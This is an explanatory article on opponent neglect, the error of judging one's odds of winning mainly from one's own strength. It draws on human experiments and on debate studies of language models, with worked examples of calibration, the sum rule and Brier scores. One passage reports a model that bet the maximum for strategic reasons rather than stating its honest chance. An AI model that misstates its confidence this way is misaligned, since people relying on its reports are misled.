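# Do AI agents ignore the opponent when they judge their chances of winning?

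## What does it mean to neglect the opponent when judging one's odds?

Opponent neglect is the error of estimating one's chance of winning a contest mainly from one's own strength or circumstances, with too little weight on the opponent's. Psychologists have studied it in people since at least 2003. More recent experiments bear on whether AI systems that run on language models, the programs behind chatbots, make the same error.

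Suppose two copies of one language model are about to debate whether professors should engage in public advocacy within their field. The motion comes from *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), which set it for ten models. The copies write their opening speeches at the same time, so neither has read the other's. The copy arguing for the motion gives three arguments with examples, rates its speech as strong and puts its chance of winning at 70%. The copy arguing against does the same and also arrives at 70%. Only one can win, and since they are the same model, nearly everything the first could list in its own favour is also true of its opponent. Over a hundred such debates, the two copies would predict a total of 140 wins when only 100 are possible.

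### Why a good performance is not enough

Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, start from the observation that success in a competition depends on relative strength. If only the top 15% of a class receive an A on an exam, a score of 90 out of 100 earns an A when the other students found the exam hard, but not when most of them scored 95.

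A competitor's own performance carries some information about who will win, though often less than it seems to. In the example of the two copies, suppose speech quality is measured in points above or below the usual level, and the first copy's speech scores +3. Luck or an easy side of the motion may explain part of that score, but part comes from the model's skill, which the opponent shares. If shared causes account for two thirds of the variance in quality, the first copy should expect the opposing speech to score about +2, leaving it a lead of about 1 point. A copy that counts all 3 points as its lead has neglected the opponent, even though it has not yet read the opponent's speech.

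The same mistake is possible when an agent can see both speeches. Suppose both score +3. Weighing them equally gives a difference of zero, but counting the opponent's speech at half weight gives a false lead of 1.5 points. If the motion is so awkward that both speeches score −2, half weight on the opponent gives −2 + 1 = −1, and both copies expect to lose. Opponent neglect therefore means giving the opponent less weight than oneself, and it can make an agent too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Windschitl and colleagues give the example of marching bands that learn of cold weather on the day of a competition. Each band thinks mainly about its own cold fingers, so optimism falls across all the bands, although exactly one of them will still win.

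### How researchers ask for a win estimate

The competitors here are AI agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as systems that pursue goals, usually ones a user has set in ordinary language, by combining a language model with tools such as memory or a web browser. Some contests require much less, such as a debate, where an agent needs only a goal (to win), a transcript to read and the ability to write the next speech.

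A win estimate is the probability of winning that a competitor states when asked. Researchers ask a language model for one by adding a line to the prompt, the text the model responds to. Most research on such questions concerns factual answers rather than contests. For example, one prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reads "Provide the probability that your answer is correct", with variants that use a scale of 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0% to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares three methods. The first asks the model for a percentage. The second has it pick one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers convert to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The third asks it whether an answer is true and measures the probability it assigns to "true" as its next word.

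Prasad and Nguyen adapted the percentage method to debates. After each of three speeches, a model entered a "confidence bet" from 0 to 100 in one field and its reasons in another. In most versions of the experiment, the opponent could see neither, so the model had no motive to bluff.

A bet of 80 tokens is weaker evidence of a belief than a plain answer of 80% would be, however, because a debater doesn't do best by betting its honest probability. By the rule that Prasad and Nguyen describe, each debater starts with 100 tokens, and the winner receives both the loser's bet and its own. If this means the winner only gets its own stake back, a larger bet increases the possible loss but not the possible gain, so the best bet is zero at any odds. If the winner receives its own bet as an extra payout, the best bet is all 100 tokens when the chance of winning is above 50% and zero when it is below.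 One model reasoned in private that its copy would surely bet high, and that it should therefore bet the maximum. Such cases seem to have been a minority, since a separate model judged that between 83.5% and 94.4% of bets matched the written reasons, depending on the version of the experiment.

According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the confidence levels models state are mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly multiples of 5. *DirEAG* (2026), a paper on confidence in mathematical answers, reasonably concludes from this literature that stated confidence contains useful information but should not be treated as a calibrated probability by default.

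### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A calibrated competitor that gives itself a 70% chance of winning each of a hundred contests wins about seventy. To measure calibration, researchers commonly sort the statements into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), compare the average stated probability in each bin with the actual success rate, and average the gaps. The result depends a good deal on how the probabilities are obtained. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 (70B), an open-weight model, about each option in a set of multiple-choice questions. The average gap was 11 percentage points when they used the model's internal probability of "true", 41 when it answered with percentages and 45 when it answered with phrases.

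Calibration is a property of a series of estimates. A competitor that puts its chance of winning at 83% and loses may still be perfectly calibrated, since it should lose 17 of every 100 contests in which it gives that estimate. Checking a series normally requires knowing who won. A debate has no answer key, unlike a multiple-choice test, so the result depends on judges, who may disagree. However, contests allow a partial check that needs no judge.

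### The sum rule

The check relies on the contest being zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. For win estimates, it is enough that there are two sides and exactly one of them wins.

Let side A take part in 100 contests. Before 60 of them it states 70%, and before the other 40 it states 40%. If A is calibrated, it wins 42 of the first group and 16 of the second, 58 in all. Its average estimate is (60 × 70% + 40 × 40%) / 100, which is also 58%. This is no accident of the numbers. Within each group a calibrated competitor's estimate equals its win rate, so over all the groups together its average estimate equals its overall win rate:

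average estimate of A = share of contests that A wins

average estimate of B = share of contests that B wins

Every contest has one winner, so the two shares add up to 1. The two averages therefore add up to 100%, and the mean over both sides is 50%.

The result holds whatever each side knows, as long as each is calibrated given that information. For example, A may have seen only its own notes and B only its own. The result also holds when one side is stronger. If A wins nine contests in ten, its estimates should average 90% and B's 10%.

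If the two sides' stated chances of winning average well above 50% over many contests, at least one side is miscalibrated, and an experimenter can establish this without knowing who won any of them. However, an average of 50% doesn't show that both sides are well calibrated. If one side always gives itself a 90% chance of winning a coin toss and the other gives itself 10%, their average is 50%, but both are badly calibrated. An average above 50% also doesn't show why a side is miscalibrated. Neglect of the opponent would raise the average when both sides are performing well, but so would a habit of stating high numbers about everything.

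### When both sides may expect to win

The rule need not hold in each separate contest if the two sides have different information, so both can state more than 50% without contradiction. For example, two players might each draw a number between 0 and 100, with all numbers equally likely and the higher number winning. Neither player can see the other's number. A player who holds 80 will win 80% of the time and should say so, and an opponent who holds 70 should say 70%. The two estimates add up to 150%, yet both players are perfectly calibrated. Both will rightly state more than 50% in a quarter of all deals and less than 50% in another quarter, and the average estimate over all deals is 50%.

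Debaters are in a similar position when they have read only their own opening speeches. Prasad and Nguyen call it "a mathematically impossible outcome" for both sides to state 75% or more. That is too strong for a single debate, because each model in their design gave its estimate before it had seen the opponent's speech from the same round. But calibration does limit how often this can happen. Whenever both sides state more than 75%, one of them loses. For high estimates to come true at least three times in four, there must be at least two other debates for each of these in which only one side stated a high number and that side won. Two calibrated debaters can therefore both exceed 75% in at most a third of their debates.

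Two sides have less room for honest disagreement about the odds as they share more information. If both know the same things and started from the same assumptions, they must assign the same probability to a win for A, so their estimates of their own chances must add up to 100% in every contest. Sharing only their estimates can be enough to bring them to agreement. In the number game, a player who hears an honest "80%" knows that the opponent holds 80. Robert Aumann proved a general version in 1976: if two rational agents start from the same assumptions and their estimates of a probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal.

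### What an inflated estimate costs

The usual measure of the damage is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), averaged over cases. Lower is better. A competitor that states p when its true chance is q can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right reflects the uncertainty of the contest and does not depend on p. The second is the penalty for misstating the odds, and it is zero only when p equals q. An agent that wants a low score therefore does best by reporting its honest estimate. The token bets did not ensure this. When the contestants are equally matched, q is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.25 + (p − 0.5)².

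| Stated chance of winning | Score after a win | Score after a loss | Expected score between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 83% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Because the penalty is squared, a small exaggeration raises it only slightly, while a large one raises it a lot. The 83% row matches the average that Prasad and Nguyen recorded after the last speech in debates between different models, all from early 2025 or before. If both sides of a debate state 83%, their scores average 0.36 whoever wins, since the winner scores 0.03 and the loser 0.69. If both had stated 50%, the average would have been 0.25.

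A score of 0.25 is not very good, though, since a competitor can get it by knowing only that the sides are equal. Players in the number game who state their true chances average about 0.17, because their own number is evidence about their chances. A competitor is right to use what it knows of its own strength, provided that it also gives proper weight to the opponent's.

Outside the laboratory, an agent that overrates its chances in this way may enter contests it should avoid or keep spending on ones it should concede. It may also refuse a fair settlement. If two evenly matched sides in a $100,000 lawsuit each put their chance of winning at 83%, the plaintiff expects to get $83,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to pay $17,000. Neither will accept a $50,000 settlement, even though it would save both of them the cost of going to court.

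## What do experiments on people show?

People do neglect their opponents when they judge their chances of winning. Psychologists have found this mainly by making contests easier or harder for everyone at once, as cold weather makes a competition harder for every marching band. People's estimates of their chances rise or fall with such changes, even though the changes help or hurt all competitors equally. Windschitl and colleagues call this a shared-circumstance effect and looked for it in six experiments with American students.

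### Grades and trivia

In the first experiment, 46 students imagined taking a sociology course in which the top 49% would get a B or better and their own results so far were average. Students who then read that the professor had fallen behind and would use the two review classes for new material rated their chance of a B or better at 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read that the professor had dropped a unit to make room for extra review rated it at 5.6, and those who read neither rated it at 5.1.

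The second experiment asked 89 students how various events would affect their chances of finishing in the top half of a class. Seventy thought an exam meant for graduate students would hurt their chances, 17 expected no effect and 2 thought it would help. Any one of the 70 could have been right, since a hard exam may change the order in which students finish, but some students would then move up, and almost nobody expected to be one of them. Adding 10 points to everyone's final score would change nobody's rank, yet 45 of the 89 thought it would help their chances. Of the 42 who saw that it would make no difference, 29 said the graduate-level exam would hurt their chances.

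The third experiment used a real contest against a single opponent. This matters because people find a group harder to judge than an individual, which alone could lead them to underrate a whole class of rivals. Fifty students came to the laboratory in pairs, chatted for five minutes and learned that they would play each other at trivia. Whoever answered more of the five questions in a category would win it, with tie-breakers if necessary. Before playing, each student estimated their chance of winning each of 30 possible categories. Other students had rated half of these as easy, such as fast food chains and driving rules, and half as hard, such as Baroque music and home insurance.

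Students who answered in percentages gave themselves an average chance of 63% in the easy categories and 19% in the hard ones. Each category would have one winner, so by the sum rule both averages should have been close to 50%. The average was 70% for fast food chains and 7% for home insurance. All 50 students, including those who answered on a seven-point scale, were more hopeful about the easy categories than the hard ones.

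The percentages average about 41% over all 30 categories, so the students did not generally overrate their chances. The size of a student's easy-hard gap was also not significantly related to their score on a standard optimism questionnaire.

### Egocentrism and focalism

Windschitl and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. Egocentrism is giving more weight to facts about oneself than to facts about others, whichever side the question is about. Focalism is giving more weight to whichever side or outcome the question names. The question "What is the chance that you will win?" cannot distinguish between them, because the side it names is the person answering.

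In the fourth experiment, therefore, half of the 160 students estimated their own chance of winning each category of the same trivia game, and half estimated their competitor's. If focalism were the only cause, students judging the competitor would think mainly about what the competitor knew, and would give the competitor high chances in easy categories and low chances in hard ones. If egocentrism were the only cause, a student would think "I know a lot about driving rules" and conclude that the competitor would probably lose, so students would rate the competitor's chances low where they rated their own high, and high where they rated their own low.

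| | Easy categories | Hard categories | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chances, as students stated them | 55% | 25% | +30.2 points |
| Competitor's chances, if only focalism were at work | 55% | 25% | +30.2 points |
| Competitor's chances, if only egocentrism were at work | 45% | 75% | −30.2 points |
| Competitor's chances, as students stated them | 48% | 57% | −9.1 points |

The gap reversed direction and shrank by more than two thirds. Focalism alone cannot explain the reversal, and egocentrism alone cannot explain the shrinkage. If the two tendencies simply add together, egocentrism accounts for about 20 of the original 30 points and focalism for about 10. Their effects go in the same direction in the first version of the question (20 + 10) and in opposite directions in the second (20 − 10).

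The wording also made the answers inconsistent with each other. In the hard categories, students on average gave themselves a 25% chance of winning and their competitors 57%, which adds up to only 82%. Focalism appears even when people are not comparing themselves with anyone. Windschitl and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Moore and Kim (2002), in which people took an easy or a hard quiz and then bet that one randomly chosen person had outscored another. They bet more after the easy quiz.

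The students understood that the categories they found easy would also be easy for their competitor. They rated their own knowledge of each category and their competitor's from 1 to 7. On average, they gave themselves 4.9 in easy categories and 2.1 in hard ones, and their competitors 5.0 and 2.5. Although they rated the competitor's knowledge of the easy categories slightly above their own, they still put their own chances of winning in those categories at 55%.

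Windschitl and colleagues also tested more directly how students used the two knowledge ratings in their estimates. Most categories were easy for both players or hard for both, so the two ratings tended to rise and fall together, and a simple correlation could not show which one a student was using. They therefore ran a path analysis, a form of regression, on each student's 30 estimates to measure how strongly each rating predicted the win estimate when the other stayed the same. If a student weighed both sides equally, the two effects would be similar in size and opposite in sign. When students judged their own chances, their own knowledge predicted the estimates and the competitor's knowledge had little or no effect, but both ratings predicted the estimates of students who judged the competitor's chances.

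The students' written explanations of two of their estimates are consistent with this. When the question was about their own chances, 91% of their references to either player were to themselves. The figure was still 80% when the question was about the competitor's chances.

### Knowing the opponent

A stranger's knowledge of Russian literature is hard to guess after five minutes of conversation, so it can be reasonable to give it less weight than one's own. If not knowing the opponent is part of the cause, the error should be smaller when people play someone they know. In the fifth experiment, 54 students imagined playing either a stranger they had recently seen or a friend they knew well. Against a stranger, they put their chances at 62% in easy categories and 31% in hard ones. Against a friend, they put them at 56% and 45%, so the gap fell from about 32 points to 11. Most of the improvement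 was in the hard categories, where students playing a stranger had been far too pessimistic. In the path analysis, students also took a friend's knowledge into account much more than a stranger's.

Radzevick and Moore (2008) reached a similar explanation in *Myopic biases in competitions*, based on three studies using laboratory and field data. People were more confident when their own side was strong, however strong the competition was. The researchers traced this to people having better information about their own side, partly because they prefer to look for information about it. So a competitor who studies only its own record will know little about the opponent, even when the facts are freely available.

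But better information probably doesn't remove the whole error. Students who played a friend still had a gap of 11 points, and students in the fourth experiment largely ignored their own ratings of the competitor. The 45 students who welcomed 10 extra points for everyone also had all the information they needed, since they were told that everyone would get the points.

### From estimates to decisions

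People risk nothing when they estimate their chances on a questionnaire, so the sixth experiment looked at bets. In groups of three to five, 97 students played four hands of poker for chips. In half of the hands, the threes, the nines and two of the jacks were wild, so the holder could count them as any card. Wild cards make good hands more common for every player, so they give no one an advantage before the deal. Players still bet between 23% and 29% more chips when wild cards were in play. They already bet more in the first round, before anyone had looked at their cards. However, poker bets are a rough measure of confidence. Players had to match the others' bets to stay in, so one bold player could raise the whole table's betting, and some may have bet more because they found the wild cards exciting.

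The best-known study of such decisions concerns starting a business. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, set out to test whether too many firms enter markets because their founders overrate their own skill. In each round of their game, players learned the "capacity" of a market, which was two, four, six or eight, and decided without consulting one another whether to enter. Those who stayed out kept the $10 they started with. Entrants who ranked within the capacity shared $50, with the largest share for the highest rank, and every other entrant lost $10. If the capacity is c and at least c players enter, the combined profit of all E entrants is

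50 − 10(E − c)

With a capacity of four, for example, nine entrants make a combined profit of zero, and each further entrant costs the group another $10.

In half of the rounds, players' ranks were random. In the other half, ranks depended on skill at puzzles or at a quiz about sports and current events. Players did the puzzles or quiz after making all their decisions. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a general taste for risk should affect both equally. Extra entry in the skill rounds therefore suggests that players thought they would rank higher than chance would place them. For some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo also told people in advance that performance on sports or current events trivia would affect their pay, so those who volunteered were likely to be good at it.

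*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the game with 118 students in New Zealand. The table shows the average combined profit per round in both studies.

| Study and players | Random rank | Rank by skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary recruits | $19.79 | $10.83 | $8.96 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, volunteers who knew that skill would count | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $27.09 |
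| Danková and Servátka, ordinary recruits | $25.21 | $23.75 | $1.46 |
| Danková and Servátka, volunteers who knew that skill would count | $33.33 | $28.54 | $4.79 |

In the original study, when payoffs depended on skill rather than chance, roughly one more person entered per round among ordinary recruits and nearly three more among the volunteers. Camerer and Lovallo called the volunteers' mistake reference group neglect, which means failing to consider that the others who chose to compete are also skilled. Someone who knows more about sports than 80% of students has good reason to be confident on campus, but may be only average among people who answered an invitation to a sports quiz.

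Failing to foresee how many others would enter does not fully explain the players' decisions to enter. Camerer and Lovallo paid them for correctly predicting the number of entrants. Players in the skill contests expected to make money themselves while the other entrants lost it, according to *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015).

The replication gives this account much less support. Across all sessions, profits were only about $3 lower when skill decided the ranks, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). When the researchers left out two sessions whose rounds were not properly comparable, the difference was about $4, but the evidence for it was still weak (p = 0.08). They did not detect a larger effect among the volunteers. In a second experiment that ranked players by how well they added numbers, neither skill nor the form of the invitation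 made a difference.

Danková and Servátka emphasise that six of the eight original sessions had only male players, while half of their own players were women. Women who volunteered for the sports quiz entered less often than the men, which was sensible because they scored lower. But gender does not convincingly explain the whole discrepancy. In the New Zealand data, men did not respond to the skill rounds significantly more than women did. Entry also seems to have been lower even when ranks were random, since those rounds were much more profitable than in the original. Reference group neglect is a plausible mistake, but the evidence for it from this game is fragile. The evidence for the easy-hard gap is stronger, since Windschitl and colleagues found it in each of their three trivia experiments.

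People also neglect the competition when they decide which contests to enter. *What Competition?* (Moore, Oesch and Zietsma, 2007) studied company founders, professionals who had considered founding a company and decided against it, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence or incompetence and paid relatively little attention to the competition. According to Collins's summary in *Overconfidence*, the researchers also varied the difficulty of the task, and too many people entered when the industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard. Neglecting the competition can therefore lead people to miss good opportunities as well as to crowd into markets.

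To measure what this costs, Cain and colleagues gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then had them choose which to compete on. One competition had a $90 prize and the other a $45 prize, and in each, people who ranked higher got more tickets in a draw for the prize. Of the 160, 107 chose the easy quiz. They could expect to win $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard quiz, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch. The easy quiz was almost as popular with the $45 prize (64% chose it) as with the $90 prize (70%). Participants did predict that more people would choose the easy quiz, so like Camerer and Lovallo's players, they entered despite expecting many competitors.

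Entry decisions are weaker evidence than win estimates, because too many people can enter a market even when nobody is biased. The entrants are mostly people who happened to overrate the opportunity, since those who happened to underrate it stay out. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, a theoretical paper on fallible judgment, shows that this can produce excess entry even if all the potential entrants are underconfident.

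### College debaters

In most of these contests, people perform separately and then compare results, as in an essay competition. Windschitl and colleagues left open whether competitors pay more attention to the opponent in contests such as tennis or a civil lawsuit, where one side does well at the other's expense. Debaters prepare their own cases but must also answer each other, so debate shares features with both kinds of contest.

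Meer and Van Wesep (2007), in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, compared American college debaters' estimates of their chances of winning with the results of their rounds. The estimates averaged about 65%, with a wide spread, and the results showed that the debaters were overconfident. The sum rule alone could not have shown this, because the debaters in the sample may have been better than their opponents.

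Experienced debaters were still overconfident, but their predictions were more accurate. Both can be true if debaters learn to tell promising rounds from difficult ones. Suppose a novice states a 65% chance of winning before every round and wins half of them. With experience, the same debater states 85% before rounds with a true chance of 70%, and 45% before rounds with a true chance of 30%. If the two kinds of round are equally common, the estimates are still 15 points too high on average, but the expected Brier score falls from 0.27 to 0.23 (lower is better).

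Meer and Van Wesep took their result as support for a theory by Compte and Postlewaite (2004), who argued that overconfidence may persist because confidence improves performance. The support is indirect, because the same pattern would appear if debaters learned to judge their opponents better but always stayed a little too hopeful, whether or not confidence helped them win. We also can't tell from the 65% average how much of the overconfidence comes from neglecting the opponent.

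## How can neglect of the opponent be told apart from ordinary overconfidence?

A high win estimate, such as the college debaters' 65%, can come from neglecting the opponent or from general optimism. To tell them apart, a researcher has to see how the estimate changes when the contest does. A simple model shows which changes to look for.

### A model with two weights

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and −1 means 27%. A competitor forms its win estimate like this:

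log-odds of the win estimate = b + (weight on self × own strength) − (weight on opponent × opponent's strength)

Strength here means how well a side performs in this contest relative to the usual level, so an easy task raises it for both sides. For simplicity, let the true log-odds of winning equal one's own strength minus the opponent's. A calibrated competitor then has b = 0 and both weights equal to 1. General optimism means that b is above zero, and opponent neglect means that the opponent's strength gets less weight than one's own.

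Suppose two evenly matched sides face an easy task, so each has a strength of 1. A general optimist with b = 1 and equal weights gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, or a 73% chance of winning. A competitor with b = 0 that ignores its opponent completely gets 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which is also 73%. On a hard task, where both sides have a strength of −1, the optimist gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and still states 73%, but the neglectful competitor gets 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 and states 27%.

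High confidence on both sides of a debate, such as Prasad and Nguyen found, therefore cannot show whether the debaters neglected their opponents or were simply overconfident. Debates between language models may be especially uninformative. A fluent model can write a competent speech on almost any motion, so the hard tasks on which the two explanations make different predictions may hardly ever come up.

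A competitor can also overstate its chances when it is the favourite and understate them when it is the underdog. If both weights are 2 instead of 1, a side with a true chance of 73% states 88%, and its opponent states 12% instead of 27%. Both sides are badly calibrated, but neither favours itself, and the two estimates still add up to 100%. Neither side neglects its opponent, because neglect depends on the relative size of the two weights, which are equal here.

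### Overestimation and overplacement

A competitor may weigh both sides equally and still go wrong because it has misjudged their strengths. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimation, which is thinking that one's own performance is better than it is, from overplacement, which is rating oneself too high relative to others. They measure overplacement as

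(own estimated score − other's estimated score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

For example, a debater might rate its own speech and its opponent's speech 9 out of 10 when judges would give each 7. It has overestimated its own speech by 2 points, but its overplacement is (9 − 9) − (7 − 7) = 0.

Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

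| Quizzes | Actual own score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but wrongly thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Cain and colleagues measured both errors among people choosing which quiz to compete on. Overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others, contributed most to the choice, while overestimation was, if anything, related to staying out.

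Research on language models has mostly measured overestimation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap grew with difficulty because confidence fell less than accuracy. These tasks had no opponent, but the result complicates comparisons between easy and hard contests. If a model's rating of its own performance barely falls on a hard task, its win estimate will stay high even if it ignores the opponent completely, and it will look generally overconfident.

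*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) came closer to measuring overplacement. It had models, including GPT-4o, answer questions in the role of people with different levels of expertise and state their confidence in each role. It compared the models' miscalibration in these roles with their miscalibration when answering as themselves. But the roles were not rivals whose strength the models had to judge, and nobody could win or lose.

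### When leaning on one's own score is rational

Moore and Healy explain their quiz results without assuming that people neglect others. Someone who scores unusually well can't be sure whether the quiz was easy or she was good at it, so it is sensible for her to conclude that it was a bit of both. If the quiz was easy, others probably did well too, but whatever part of the score came from her own skill puts her ahead of them.

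Suppose that

score = shared ease + own skill

where ease and skill are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A competitor sees that its own score is 1 and knows nothing about its opponent's. Ease accounts for half of the variance in scores, so the best guess is that the task was 0.5 easier than usual. The opponent's skill is unknown and averages 0, so the opponent's expected score is also 0.5.

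That guess is uncertain. Ease still has a variance of 0.5 once the competitor has seen its own score, and the opponent's skill has a variance of 1, which makes 1.5 in all. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean, the chance of winning is

Φ((1 − 0.5) / √1.5) = Φ(0.41) = 66%

A competitor that neglects the opponent completely does not use its own score to estimate the opponent's. It expects the opponent to score 0, with the full variance of 2, and calculates its chance of winning as Φ(1 / √2) = Φ(0.71) = 76%. The justified probability is 66%, so only 10 of its 26 percentage points above 50% are an error.

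Now suppose the organiser announces that the task was exactly 1 unit easier than usual. That accounts for the competitor's whole score, so its skill must be average. The best guess is that the opponent's skill is average too, so the right estimate is 50%. If the competitor still says 76%, uncertainty about the task's difficulty can't explain the error.

The same arithmetic shows that a gap between easy and hard tasks does not prove neglect. If competitors aren't told that a task is 1 unit easier than usual, 84% of them will see a score above 0, and all of those should state more than a 50% chance of winning. Rational estimates average 65% on that task and 35% on a task 1 unit harder than usual. Competitors who completely neglect the opponent would average 72% and 28%. Over the whole range of tasks, both rational and neglectful competitors average 50%, so the sum rule cannot be used to tell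 them apart. If an experimenter uses only easy tasks, both will average more than 50%.

The economists Benoît and Dubra (2011) make a similar argument about overconfidence in general, which Protte (2025) reviews in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*. They argue that experiments in which too many people rank themselves above the median often show only "apparent" overconfidence, because people with limited information can reasonably hold such beliefs without being biased. However, some later studies that met their stricter criteria still found people who seemed overconfident.

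Decisions to compete can also reflect motives other than confidence. In an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005), people voted on whether a bonus should go to the better half of the group on a vocabulary test or depend on a die roll. Most chose the die when the test was hard and the money was real, which suggested that they expected to do worse than others. In Protte's replication, nearly three quarters chose the test, some of them partly because they liked to be in control.

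The quiz model cannot fully explain the trivia results described earlier, because those players could see which categories were easy but still made little use of their own ratings of the competitor. Whether they had good reason to discount those ratings is a separate dispute.

### How much egocentrism is justified?

In *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, Chambers and Windschitl (2004) treat giving both sides equal weight as the standard for a good comparison. They also describe two ways a rational person might depart from that standard, both of which arise because people usually know more about themselves than about others.

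Suppose a debater is sure that its own speech deserves +3, and has heard from an unreliable source that the opponent's also deserves +3. If the source's report should count for only half, the debater can either lower its estimate of the opponent to +1.5 and weigh the two sides equally, or leave the estimate at +3 and give it half weight. Both methods are reasonable, and both give the debater a lead of 1.5. Doing both at once would give it a lead of 2.25, which is too large. A low weight on the opponent is therefore not necessarily a mistake, since it may correct for an unreliable estimate that the competitor has not already adjusted.

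Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008), in *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*, tested whether people neglect an opponent because they know less about them. In one study, 32 students predicted a trivia contest between a high school acquaintance and a stranger sitting next to them. They gave the acquaintance a 62% chance of winning in easy categories and 45% in hard ones. The students were not competing, so thinking about themselves can't explain the pattern. They relied mainly on what they knew about the acquaintance.

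In another study, 150 students played generals about to go to war. The two armies were either both strong or both weak. Each student saw ten ratings of their own army and either one or ten ratings of the enemy's.

| Ratings of the enemy | Chance of winning, both strong | Chance of winning, both weak | Weight on own army | Weight on enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 54% | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Ten | 52% | 57% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

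The weights come from a regression of students' win estimates on their ratings of the two armies. With equal information, students gave the enemy much more weight, and the remaining difference between the weights could easily be chance. Students also seemed to have some general optimism. Those with one rating of the enemy put their chances above 50% even when both armies were weak, and their estimates averaged about 60%. If strong armies count as +1 and weak ones as −1, the two-weight model gives a b of roughly 0.4 and a difference between the weights of roughly 0.3, so neglect of the enemy and general optimism can occur together.

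But unequal information does not explain everything. When Kruger and colleagues asked about the stranger's chances instead of the acquaintance's, students relied less on what they knew about the acquaintance, although they had the same information. Chambers and Windschitl describe similar evidence. Weinstein and Lachendro (1982) told one group about the risks that others faced and asked a second group only to think about those risks. Unrealistic optimism fell by similar amounts in both groups. If people had only lacked information, thinking about others should not have helped. Kruger (1999) also found that people compared themselves with others less accurately when they had to do another mental task at the same time. That would be odd if people were deliberately giving themselves more weight to correct for poor information about others.

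Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, tried to measure how much of it is justified. They assumed that a player's win estimate mixes two comparisons:

win estimate = λ × own score / (own score + opponent's score) + (1 − λ) × own score / (own score + K)

The scores are the player's own guesses, and K is a general standard for a good score. The player compares its score only with the opponent's when λ = 1, and only with K when λ = 0. If a player expects both sides to score 6 and K is 4, its estimated chance of winning is 50% when λ is 1 and 60% when λ is 0.

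Pairs of students competed either at trivia or at listing as many examples of a category, such as cheeses or planets, as they could in 30 seconds. In one version of the listing contest, they first told each other how good they expected to be in each category and why. For each student, the researchers calculated the λ that best matched the student's win estimates and the λ that would best have predicted the actual wins. The table gives the averages for students who were not warned about egocentrism.

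| Contest | λ that students used | λ that best predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Listing | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Listing, after hearing the competitor | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Students were right to be more egocentric when they knew less about the competitor, but in both listing contests they were more egocentric than was justified. For trivia, the difference could have been due to chance. The justified amount of egocentrism is probably smaller than the last column suggests. Even with both players' real scores in the formula, the best λ averaged only about 0.8, because λ cannot exceed 1 and chance can only lower it.

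Egocentrism only slightly weakened the correlation between students' estimates and their wins in the first listing contest. The best λ would have raised it from 0.38 to 0.45. Correlation doesn't capture calibration, though, which egocentrism made worse in all three contests.

### The test an AI study would need

Kruger and colleagues always made the two armies equally strong and had no actual war to check the estimates against. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues had real results but did not control how strong each player was. A study of language models could fill these gaps, because researchers can set the strength of each side and run the same contest hundreds of times.

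In a debate, for instance, researchers could give each side either a good or a poor file of evidence, and choose either a familiar motion or an obscure one that is hard for both sides. With a hundred debates in each of the eight combinations, the standard error of each win rate would be about 5 percentage points.

The two strengths have to vary separately. If they are always equal, the two-weight model shrinks to

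log-odds of the win estimate = b + (weight on self − weight on opponent) × shared strength

and a competitor with weights of 1 and 0.5 looks exactly like one with weights of 0.5 and 0. Mismatched debates make it possible to estimate each weight. Changing the difficulty for both sides then provides a check. Ease adds to both strengths, so its effect should equal the difference between the weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, a task that is 1 unit easier should raise the log-odds by 0.6. If the rise is much smaller, the competitor probably allows for difficulty that both sides share but still neglects what is particular to its opponent.

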